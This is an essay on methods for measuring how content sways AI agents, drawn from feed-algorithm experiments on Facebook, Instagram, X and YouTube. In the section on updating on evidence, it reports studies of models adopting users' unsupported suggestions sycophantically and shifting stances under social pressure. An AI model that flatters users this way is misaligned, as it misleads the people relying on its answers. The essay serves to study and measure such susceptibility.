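# What field experiments on social media feeds teach about measuring how content influences AI agents

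## Feeds, attitudes and what it means to measure susceptibility

A social media feed is the stream of posts a user sees when they open a service such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter). On most large services, software called the feed algorithm selects and orders those posts. Since 2015, researchers have tried to measure whether feed algorithms change what people think about politics, and their results disagree. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 changed what people saw without any detectable change in polarization, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). An experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, did find a shift in some political opinions.

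The same measurement problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. An agent that compares hotels or drafts a policy brief reads pages that strangers wrote and a search engine ranked, and these pages may change what the agent states and does. Experimenters can copy an agent, reset it and run it thousands of times, none of which they can do with a person. They should therefore be able to avoid some mistakes of the human experiments, but they still need to work out which ones, and which new mistakes experiments on agents introduce.

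### How a feed algorithm works

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the usual recommendation process in four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items, scores each candidate for the particular user, and reorders the results for secondary aims such as variety.

X is unusually well documented, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release and found that the "For You" feed starts from some 1,700 candidate posts, some by accounts the user follows and some by strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the formula that turns those predictions into a score:

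$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the description X (2026) published with its newer code, blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

In an invented example, a question about rents has a 2% chance of a reply from this user, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A joke has chances of 0.5%, 5% and 30% and scores about 0.27, so the question ranks higher. Li and Gao note that X published a reply weight of 5.0 in August 2026. If the other two weights stay the same, the question now scores 0.16 and the joke about 0.23, so the joke ranks higher. Two experiments that both "switch on the algorithm", three years apart, may therefore give their subjects quite different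 treatments. Outsiders also cannot fully check which treatment the subjects received, because Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X left out of the release.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why platforms predict users' reactions. A platform may care about revenue or satisfied users, but it cannot connect those goals to the choice of one post at one moment. Clicks and replies give immediate feedback on every post.

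A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, usually including whatever those accounts reshare. Switching a user between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one therefore changes both the order of the posts and their sources. A feed's name doesn't always indicate its type. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 news report that X now ranks even its "Following" feed by algorithm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts in For You than in Following. This shows that ranking changes exposure, the content that reaches someone, but not whether that exposure changes anyone's mind.

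### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Suppose people who use the algorithmic feed hold more extreme views than people who chose the chronological one. The feed may have changed their views, people with extreme views may prefer the algorithmic feed, or age may influence both. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured. If a coin flip decides who gets which feed, the two groups will differ in age, earlier views and every other trait only by chance, and these chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. A later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the assignment.

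The experiment measures the effect of being assigned a feed, which is not quite the same as the effect of using it. Suppose a researcher assigns 1,000 users to a chronological feed and leaves another 1,000 with the algorithm. Two months later, the researcher measures affective polarization, the gap in points between a person's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party. The chronological group averages 48 and the other group 50. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, −2 points, so it includes 200 people in the chronological group who switched back to the algorithm on the first day.

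If the assignment did nothing to those 200, the other 800 must account for the whole difference, and the effect on them is −2/0.8 = −2.5 points. This is the complier effect, the average effect among people who take the treatment when assigned to it and otherwise do not. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of field experimenters, gives the main condition, that the assignment may influence the outcome only through the treatment. Someone who switched back out of annoyance and stayed annoyed violates this condition. Someone who switched back after three weeks received part of the treatment, and EGAP warns that this biases the usual estimator. A regulator who wants to know what a new default setting would do should probably look at the intention-to-treat effect anyway, since real users will also switch back.

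Two points on one scale may mean more than two points on another, so researchers often divide effects by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much scores vary between subjects. If the SD of affective polarization is 20 points, an effect of −2 points is −0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. The standardized effect depends on who is in the sample. Among party activists whose scores have an SD of only 10 points, the same two-point drop is −0.20 SD.

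This dependence is a problem with agents. If one agent answers the same question 200 times, its answers may vary so little that a trivial shift equals several SDs. Percentage points are often the safer unit, and anyone who reports an SD effect for agents has to state whether the spread is between repeated runs, questions or models.

### How content reaches an AI agent

A language model's context is everything it takes as input when it produces its next output. Text can enter the context from the user's message, a web page the agent opens, the result of another tool, or notes that the system saved in an earlier session and inserts into a later one (stored memory). Training data, by contrast, shaped the model's parameters before anyone gave the agent a task, so its influence remains after the context is cleared and is present in every copy of the model.

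An agent reading search results is somewhat like a person reading a feed, because both see only a few items that software has picked from a vast pool. But the agent usually reads to complete a task, which makes it more like a person searching than a person scrolling. People also skip much of what is in their feeds. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Instagram reported that users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. With an agent, the experimenter can log the exact text that entered the context, but can't tell from the log how much any of it influenced the model.

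The channel through which a text reaches a model makes some difference to its effect, but where the text says it comes from seems to matter more. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models everyday organizational decisions along with accounts of failures or of smooth operation elsewhere. When they moved these accounts from a user message into a tool result, four of five models still became more cautious after accounts of failure and less cautious after accounts of success. The fifth, Mistral Small 3.2, became *less* cautious after accounts of failure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attached a wrong answer to factual questions and varied its supposed source. An answer from a lookup tool was among the most influential, but for most models it had nearly the same effect when a user reported what the tool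 had said.

The amount of content that reaches a model also depends on the route. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models either read long documents on political topics or research such topics on the web. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases after reading and in 10.8% after research; for GPT-5 the figures were 13.5% and 1.7%. The research agents kept mostly short excerpts and summaries. This raises the same compliance problem as in experiments on people. If an experimenter pastes a passage into the context, compliance is full and the intention-to-treat effect equals the complier effect. If the agent does its own searching, the two effects can differ.

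The larger gain comes from copying and resetting agents. Nobody can observe the same person with and without two months of an algorithmic feed, which is why human experiments need large groups. But an experimenter can start identical copies of an agent from the same state and give the content to only one. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post when a given number of its contacts had done so. They put each combination to the model 200 times, and no query included anything from the others.

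Those 200 answers describe one model under one prompt, and treating them as a sample of 200 subjects would be a serious mistake. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) avoids this by counting repeated answers as technical replicates, like repeated readings from one thermometer, and basing its uncertainty on the variation between 36 separate scenarios. Resetting also has a drawback, because an agent that people actually use may have months of stored memory, and a measurement on fresh copies could miss its effects.

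### Susceptibility as a curve

A dose is a stated, controlled amount of exposure, such as the number of posts for one side in a feed of fixed length. Let $f_{a,c,y}(d)$ be the average of outcome $y$ for agent $a$ after dose $d$ of content of kind $c$. Susceptibility is the change in response per unit of dose. Between two doses it is

$$\frac{f_{a,c,y}(d_2)-f_{a,c,y}(d_1)}{d_2-d_1}$$

One number would describe the curve for that agent, content and outcome if the curve were a straight line, but there is little reason to expect that. For example, two agents might rate a proposed tax from 0 to 100 after reading a feed of 20 posts. Agent A's rating goes from 50 to 60 after two favorable posts and stays there however many more it reads. Agent B's rating stays at 50 through eight favorable posts and reaches 85 at twelve. A test with five favorable posts would make A look susceptible and B immune,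 while a test with twelve would show B moving three and a half times as far as A.

Baumann and Starnini found real curves that are about as irregular. The model shared a post with probability 0.01 at most when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but with probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Both are 20% of contacts, so the proportion alone does not define a dose. With one of three contacts sharing, the model shared a post on the right to own a gun with probability 0.82, but each of three posts on migration and policing with probability 0.23 or less. I don't expect these numbers to hold for a frontier model, but they show that the response can depend on the post even when the model and prompt stay fixed.

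How models rank in susceptibility also depends on the kind of content and the outcome measured. In the experiments of Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than Claude 4 Sonnet after debate (54.7% against 24.9%) but less often after reading (13.5% against 18.4%). The debates concerned safety and moral dilemmas and the reading concerned politics, so either the format or the topic could explain the reversal. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated position in 13.0% of cases and its choice of action in 25.6%. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested directly whether agents whose stance shifts more easily also change their behavior more in coding and web research, and found no reliable relation. A modest link is still possible, but this result does not support using stated opinions as a stand-in for actions.

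The size of the effect can also depend on the direction in which the content pushes. In the decision tasks of Zheng and colleagues, accounts of failure lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of less cautious choices by 50 percentage points, while accounts of success raised it by only 17. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two effects were nearly equal, at 40 points for failure and 42 for success. Averaging the sizes of the two effects would make the models look more alike than they are.

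### Updating on evidence and other influence

An agent with zero susceptibility would be useless, because it would book a hotel even after reading that the hotel had closed. Any measurement therefore needs a rule for which changes are legitimate. Shapira and colleagues sensibly propose judging a change by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct, since an agent can reach a wrong answer from good evidence or a right one from a baseless assertion.

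Their results show what goes wrong without such a rule. Judged only by how often they adopted a user's unsupported suggestion, Claude Opus 5 (21% of cases) looks much sounder than Claude Sonnet 5 (78%). But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it in only 27% of cases, against 98% for Sonnet. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so much of Opus's apparent resistance looks like stubbornness.

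Guo and Cui designed their experiment to separate the two influences. They hold a proposition fixed, for example that a patient should receive antibiotics, and independently vary whether the model gets a relevant new fact and whether somebody with a stake in the matter presses for the conclusion without adding any fact. Suppose a model puts the probability at 40% with neither, 65% with the fact alone, 50% with pressure alone and 70% with both. The fact raises the probability by 25 points without pressure and by 20 points with it, so the evidence effect is the average, 22.5 points. Pressure raises it by 10 points without the fact and by 5 points with it, so the pressure effect is 7.5 points. Comparing only the 40% with the 70% would not show how much of the 30-point shift was warranted.

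Experiments on human feeds can rarely make this separation, because posts about immigration mix facts, slogans and social pressure, and there is no agreed correct attitude to score people against. Experimenters can give agents tasks that have a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues asked models for the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, then added reviews that discussed only packaging, appearance and other things not on the list. The probability of a wrong choice more than doubled. Reviews that praised the wrong product raised the probability that a model would choose it by 19 percentage points, and reviews that criticized it raised that probability by 17, so a text's slant does not reliably predict the direction of its influence.

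On the decision tasks, they also tried reminding the models to read critically. The reminder cut the effect of the accounts of failure by about 37%, but it also made the models more cautious when they had read no accounts, lowering their rate of less cautious choices from about 43% to 34%. Part of the apparent gain in resistance came from this lower starting point, which an experimenter would have missed by looking only at the difference between exposed and unexposed agents.

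## Filter bubbles, exposure diversity and who selects the content

In most of the agent experiments described so far, the researchers chose what the model read. On social media, users and the algorithm both select what users read. Users choose which accounts to follow, which determines much of what could reach their feeds. The algorithm ranks those posts, and users then click on a few. Each step is a filter, and an experimenter who changes one usually leaves the others in place.

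The activist Eli Pariser made the ranking filter famous in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Pariser, who leans left, had noticed that conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on their links less often than on his liberal friends' links. He argued that algorithms learn what people already like, show them more of it and remove the rest, and that users neither ask for this nor notice it. A filter bubble in the full sense is a feed that contains little except what the user already agrees with.

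The filter bubble claim is that ranking removes opposing views beyond what users would remove themselves, and that this loss changes people's opinions. Researchers can check the first part from records of what people saw, but they need an experiment to test the second.

### What each filter removed on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, made the first large measurement of this kind. All three worked for Facebook. From July 2014 to January 2015, they followed 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning in their profiles, and used a classifier to pick out links to "hard" news such as politics and world affairs. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, and called it cross-cutting for a user if mainly people on the other side shared it. The score therefore describes a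 story's audience rather than its content, so a liberal column that conservatives share to mock it would look more conservative than it is.

The table gives the cross-cutting share of hard news at each stage. The first two rows are published figures, and the last two are approximations from the paper's ratios for ranking and clicking. Ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a congenial one, and conservatives 5% less likely. After adjusting for a story's position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they saw, and conservatives 17% less likely.

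| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

For liberals, the choice of friends removed far more opposing news than any later step. Ranking reduced the share of opposing news by only one or two percentage points for each side. More than a fifth of the hard news in a liberal's feed still came from the other side, so the average feed in this sample was not a filter bubble in Pariser's full sense.

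Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing content more than algorithms did. If "choices" means only clicks, their ratios support this only for conservatives. Ranking removed slightly more opposing content for liberals (8%) than clicking did (6%), so the conclusion holds for them only if the choice of friends also counts.

Friends shared hard news with these users 3.8 billion times, and 903 million of those links reached a screen. About three-quarters never appeared, partly because of ranking and partly because people stop scrolling. The table hardly shows this loss because it measures the mix of news rather than the amount, and both sides were affected almost equally.

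Critics first questioned the sample. In *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?* (2015), Hargittai cited the study's supplement, which reported that 9% of adult American users stated a political affiliation and that 46% of those answers fitted a left–right scale. That leaves about 4% of users, before excluding those who logged in on fewer than four days a week. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers replied that the 10.1 million users in the sample were 25% of active American adults. This implies a base of some 40 million people, so the 4% and 25% figures probably differ because they have different denominators. The researchers also reported that men and frequent users were more likely to state a leaning, and agreed that people who state one may be more political than most.

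The sample probably makes feeds look more one-sided than they were for Facebook users in general, since people with a weaker stated leaning had more cross-cutting content at every stage. It's harder to say whether the sample distorts the comparison between ranking and clicking. The first online version of the paper described its result as "conclusively" established for Facebook on average, while the printed version limits the claim to the population under study.

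The objection to the comparison itself seems more serious. Christian Sandvig, in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), argued that nobody can weigh the algorithm's effect against that of users' choices, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. He compared the paper to studying coal miners who smoke to find out whether smoking or mining is worse. The two reductions add up, and Facebook is still responsible for the smaller one.

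The filters also influence one another. Facebook's ranking depended partly on which sites a user had clicked on before, so a person who ignores conservative links in March may see fewer of them in April. The table would count April's loss under ranking, although the user's clicks helped to cause it. Facebook also suggests friends, and the table counts the resulting friendships as the user's choice. Messing, one of the 2015 researchers, later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the original claim had ignored friend recommendations. Shaw, using Facebook data from 2017 to 2019, found that a change in the ranking algorithm made the network more politically like-minded. The percentages therefore describe where opposing news dropped out, but they don't measure how much would return if Facebook removed one of the filters.

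They also describe an algorithm that no longer exists. Lazer noted in *The rise of the social algorithm* (2015) that Facebook announced three major changes to its feed after the researchers finished their analysis. Later changes were larger. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that user reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose.

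### Whether ranking separates liberals from conservatives

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise around the 2020 election in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*. They used estimated ideology scores instead of users' stated leanings, which let them cover 208 million American adults. For each item of political news, they compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it and those who reacted to it.

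Their main measure is the segregation index. If $C_j$ conservatives and $L_j$ liberals saw item $j$, and $C$ and $L$ are the totals over all items, the index is

$$S=\sum_j \frac{C_j}{C}\cdot\frac{C_j}{C_j+L_j}\;-\;\sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{C_j}{C_j+L_j}$$

The first sum is the conservative share of the audience around an average conservative, and the second is the conservative share around an average liberal. Suppose there are only two news sites, one with 80 conservative and 20 liberal readers and the other with the reverse. An average conservative is then in an audience that is 68% conservative and an average liberal in one that is 32% conservative, so the index is 0.36. According to Iyer, the index for the audiences of news sites on Facebook was around 0.35, about the same as in this example.

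González-Bailón and colleagues reported that ideological segregation was higher in the news users actually saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. They found a substantial set of sources that only conservatives read, with no liberal equivalent. That set contained most of the news that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false. Posts from pages and groups were more segregated than posts from friends.

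Messing disputes that ranking contributed to the segregation. Segregation rises from potential to actual exposure when the researchers group links by website, but not when they count each link separately. Grouping can hide segregation within a site. If 100 conservatives watch one YouTube video and 100 liberals watch another, the segregation index is 0 for YouTube as a site and 1 for the two videos. Messing suggests that links to such mixed sites may have ranked lower, which would make the audience before ranking look more mixed than it was. After Messing shared a draft, González-Bailón pointed to a breakdown in the supplement in which ranking slightly increased segregation for links from users and pages and reduced it for links from groups, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Messing had worked at Facebook and had an earlier paper to defend, but the argument about grouping is sound,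 and González-Bailón and colleagues also warn that website-level figures understate segregation.

More recent work supports the warning. For *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on expert ratings to score the slant of about a million articles from 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. The gap in slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked on was 53% larger when measured with article scores than with outlet averages.

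They also estimated that the articles that appeared in people's feeds accounted for 83% of the gap in clicks. Following and ranking together determine what appears. In a rough calculation, feeds that reflected only what friends shared would still have had at least 60% of the actual gap in exposure. Ranking, pages, groups and everything else would account for the remaining 40% at most, and the data do not separate them. Browsing sessions that began on social media were only slightly more polarized than those in which people went straight to a news site's homepage.

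Political news is also a small part of the feed. Iyer reports that posts with links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 study. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the pages and groups that 1,115 users followed and, using a wider definition, classed 18% of the available content as political. Reversing the slant of all this material would still leave most of a typical feed unchanged.

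### Experiments that changed the mix

These records don't show whether a more varied feed would change anyone's opinions. Bail and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and advocacy groups on the opposing side. Further payments depended on weekly questions about its posts.

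Republicans who received the offer to follow the liberal account were afterward more conservative than the Republican control group, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale (0.11 SD). Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect on Republicans grew with compliance, meaning how fully they followed and read the account, and reached 0.60 points (0.59 SD) for those who complied fully.

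Much of this gradient, which looks like a response to dose, comes from dividing 0.12 by the share of people who complied. The stricter the definition of compliance, the smaller that share and the larger the result. A result of 0.60 implies that about one in five complied fully. But some of the others also followed the account and read part of what it posted. If those posts affected them, 0.60 is too high, so 0.12 is the safer number.

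*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) changed only the first filter, the outlets people subscribe to. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements and randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, up to four conservative outlets, or none. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. The new subscriptions changed which news appeared in their feeds and which news sites they visited. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Those who had been offered outlets from the opposing side were less hostile toward the other party than those offered outlets from their own side, by about 0.03 SD on an index of affective polarization. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

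The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for Pariser's mechanism. Facebook showed subscribers fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones. Here ranking weakened a choice users had made, though the algorithm may have been responding to their own lack of clicks.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. The researchers varied whether the recommendations beside a video on a policy issue, such as gun control or the minimum wage, were balanced or mostly on one side. Participants chose what to watch. Slanted recommendations changed some of those choices, but the researchers found no consistent effect on policy attitudes after a single session.

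These results conflict less than they appear to. Levy and Liu both measured opinions on issues and found little or no change, while Levy's positive result concerns feelings toward a party. The outlier is the rightward shift that Bail found among Republicans. One plausible explanation is the source of the messages. Bail's participants received about 700 posts from the other side's politicians and advocates, and had a financial incentive to keep reading. Levy's participants chose to accept news outlets into their feeds and could scroll past the stories. A month of partisan messages may provoke people more than a few news stories do. But this remains a guess, because the experiments also differ in platform, year, outcome and duration, and Bail's sample was much smaller than Levy's.

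A filter bubble removes opposing content, and adding such content is also not quite the reverse. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the closest test of removing content, a 2020 experiment that reduced like-minded content by about a third without a measurable change in attitudes.

### Counterfactual bots

When a person watches one partisan video after another on YouTube, the viewing record looks the same whether the person sought out the videos or followed recommendations to them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

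The researchers started from a real person's recorded viewing history. Several bots, each with a new account, watched the first part of that history in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the videos the person had gone on to watch. Each of the others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar, or picking at random from the sidebar or the homepage. The researchers scored how partisan each bot's later videos were, compared the bots, and repeated the procedure for many people.

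On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan content than the bot that copied a person's viewing, whereas they would have ended up with more if recommendations pulled people toward such content. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. In a second test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. Their sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after roughly 30 videos, regardless of the earlier history, while the homepage changed more slowly.

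This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers to the extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019, but it's weaker evidence about active viewers. People pick appealing videos from a list rather than always taking the top recommendation. If one recommendation in ten is partisan and a viewer always chooses it, the viewer will watch only partisan videos, while a bot that picks at random will watch mostly moderate ones. The person's recorded path may also have included recommended videos, so the bot that copies it does not show what the person would have watched on a site without recommendations.

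The answer also depends on what the recommendations are compared with. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a simulation with separate parameters for what users see and how they respond, and fitted it to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. When they replaced the simulated recommendations with a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more sources and the audiences became less segregated. Campaigns to make users more careful about misinformation left segregation almost unchanged. This finding and the YouTube one can both be true, because the simulation compared recommendations with a chronological feed, while the YouTube comparison was with users' own choices. The simulation is weaker evidence, because Pisani and colleagues had to infer what users saw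 from retweets.

### When an agent chooses its own reading

Similar filters select what an AI agent reads when it searches the web. The agent writes a query, a search engine ranks the pages that match, and the agent opens some of them. Because the agent's own output determines much of what enters its context, an experimenter cannot treat what it reads as randomly assigned.

Suppose an agent has to recommend for or against rent control in 100 runs. In 50 runs it starts out leaning in favor and searches for the benefits, and eight of the ten pages it opens are favorable. In the other 50 it leans against, and two of the ten are favorable. Suppose also that the pages have no influence, and that the agent recommends rent control in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. An analyst who compares reading with recommendations would see a difference of 80 percentage points for six pages, and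 would estimate an effect of about 13 points per page when the true effect is zero.

This problem remains even if all the runs start from an identical state. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one copy may begin by asking about benefits and another about drawbacks. That first question can influence both what the copy reads and what it concludes.

The simplest remedy is to assign the pages, so that each copy of the agent has a known exposure. But the experiment then leaves out the agent's own choice of what to read, which can matter a great deal. The models that Geng and colleagues tested changed their positions much less after doing their own research than after assigned reading.

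Another option is to let the agent choose which pages to open and randomize the ranking of the search results. Suppose the experimenter moves favorable pages up the ranking in a random half of the runs. In those runs, the agent opens six favorable pages on average instead of four, and recommends rent control 54% of the time instead of 50%. The intention-to-treat effect of the ranking is 4 percentage points. Dividing this by the two extra pages gives 2 points per page, which is the correct effect only if the ranking influences the agent solely through the number of favorable pages it opens. The ranking could also influence the agent through the titles and excerpts in the search results, which it reads even for pages it never opens.

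The bot method also works well for agents. An experimenter can save an agent halfway through a task, let one copy continue with its own queries, and give another the top results for a fixed query. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to rebuild each user's profile by replaying videos and hope that YouTube treated the accounts alike, whereas a saved agent can be copied exactly. The experimenter can also record the pages that one run chose and give them to a copy that started with the opposite leaning. If both reach the same conclusion, the pages probably mattered more than the initial leaning.

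### Recommending content to agents

Agents also use platforms where someone else's software could rank content for them. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) examines Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site launched in January 2026 where only AI agents can post. The study uses ten weeks of public records covering 175,021 agents, 2.4 million posts and about a million comments in more than 6,000 forums.

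The researchers tested how well nine recommendation methods could predict which new forums an agent would join. They trained each method on the first nine weeks and had it list ten forums for every agent. A method's score is the share of an agent's new forums in the tenth week that appeared on the agent's list. Recommending the busiest forums to everyone scored 2.32%. Recommending forums that share many participants with those an agent already uses scored 2.36%, which is statistically no better. A standard method that learns a separate preference profile for each agent did worse, at 1.53%. The agents' descriptions of themselves, such as a stated interest in cryptocurrency, predicted almost nothing (0.11%).

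Having too little data on each agent could explain why the profiles failed, so Li and colleagues looked separately at agents with at least 100 posts and comments. For these agents, the profile method trailed the method based on shared participants by even more, scoring 0.24% against 0.84%. Predictions also did not get worse as the gap between training and test grew to four weeks, whereas predictions for people usually do because their interests change.

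Li and colleagues suggest that agents may have weaker lasting preferences than people, perhaps because many run on the same few models and keep little memory between sessions. The result is consistent with this but does not establish it. The test left out every forum an agent had already used, so if an agent returned to the same cryptocurrency forum every day for ten weeks, the profile method's score would not improve, even though that behavior looks very much like a stable preference. The records also contain only about 2.2 forums per active agent, and the researchers could not see which model an agent ran on or what instructions its owner had given it.

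More importantly, the study only tested prediction. Moltbook does not record which posts an agent was shown, and nobody varied the recommendations, so the study cannot show whether recommendations change what agents read, state or do. If popularity is the best predictor of agents' behavior, a platform that ranks by popularity would show most agents much the same posts. Differences between agents would then reveal little about the influence of those posts, because almost every agent would have seen them. To measure that influence, the platform would have to randomize which posts each agent receives and record them.

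## Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can randomize what its users see and record it. It did so with outside academics around the 2020 presidential election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic team and chose 15 colleagues to join them. The academics registered their analysis plans before the data were available, had the final say on the text of the papers and took no pay from Meta. Meta could not block a result. Iyer quotes the project's appointed observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced their independence.

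Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to join the experiments that changed the feed or its ads; 193,880 consented and 75,276 completed the first survey. Meta then randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of several altered feeds. The volunteers used Facebook far more than the average user, so the researchers usually weighted their results to represent Facebook users as a whole. The three feed experiments below apparently shared a control group, since the figures reported for it are the same in each. A chance oddity in that group would affect all three results.

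### Three changes to the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. Those with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. They spent some of that time on competing platforms, and Iyer reports 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

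On Facebook, political content rose from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.5%, and content from sources classed as untrustworthy rose from 2.6% to about 4.5%. Uncivil posts fell by almost half. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from cross-cutting sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took up more of the feed.

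These figures are shares of the feed, and participants spent less time reading it. If the number of posts a person sees falls in proportion to time spent, the average participant would have seen about 9% less political content in total, even though its share rose. Total untrustworthy content would have risen by about 36%, compared with a 72% rise in its share.

None of this measurably changed polarization. For Facebook users as a whole, the estimated effect on affective polarization was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.03 to 0.03. Issue polarization, or how closely someone's policy opinions match their party's, did not change detectably either, and neither did political knowledge.

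In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) left the ranking on but removed all reshared posts from a group of Facebook feeds for three months. Reshares are posts that people pass on from other accounts, and most viral posts spread this way. Political news fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed, and the share from untrustworthy sources fell by about a third. The share of posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points as posts from groups and pages replaced them. Time spent fell by only about 5%, and the interval for the effect on affective polarization again ran from −0.03 to 0.03 SD.

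But these participants did learn less news. They scored 0.07 SD lower than the control group (−0.10 to −0.04) when asked which recent events had really happened. After weighting, the estimate was −0.05 SD and no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They needed the correction because testing many outcomes will turn up a few that differ between the groups by chance.

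For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Meta lowered the rank of all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that a classifier labeled as sharing the user's political leaning. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23 with 23,377 users. The researchers used the strongest reduction that did not leave some feeds nearly empty in a pretest.

On a typical day, control participants saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Treated participants saw 255, of which 92 were like-minded. Cross-cutting sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, filling less than half of the gap left by like-minded sources, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81%. Treated participants resisted the change a little, reacting more often to each like-minded post they still saw and less often to each cross-cutting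 one. The time they spent on Facebook did not change detectably.

The estimate for affective polarization was again 0.00 SD (−0.03 to 0.02), and the researchers ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight of their main outcomes. The largest estimate was a 0.056 SD increase in how closely people's votes and candidate ratings matched their ideology, whereas people who worry about echo chambers would predict a decrease. Neither this estimate nor any of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, was statistically significant after the correction.

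### Leaving the platform, or only its political ads

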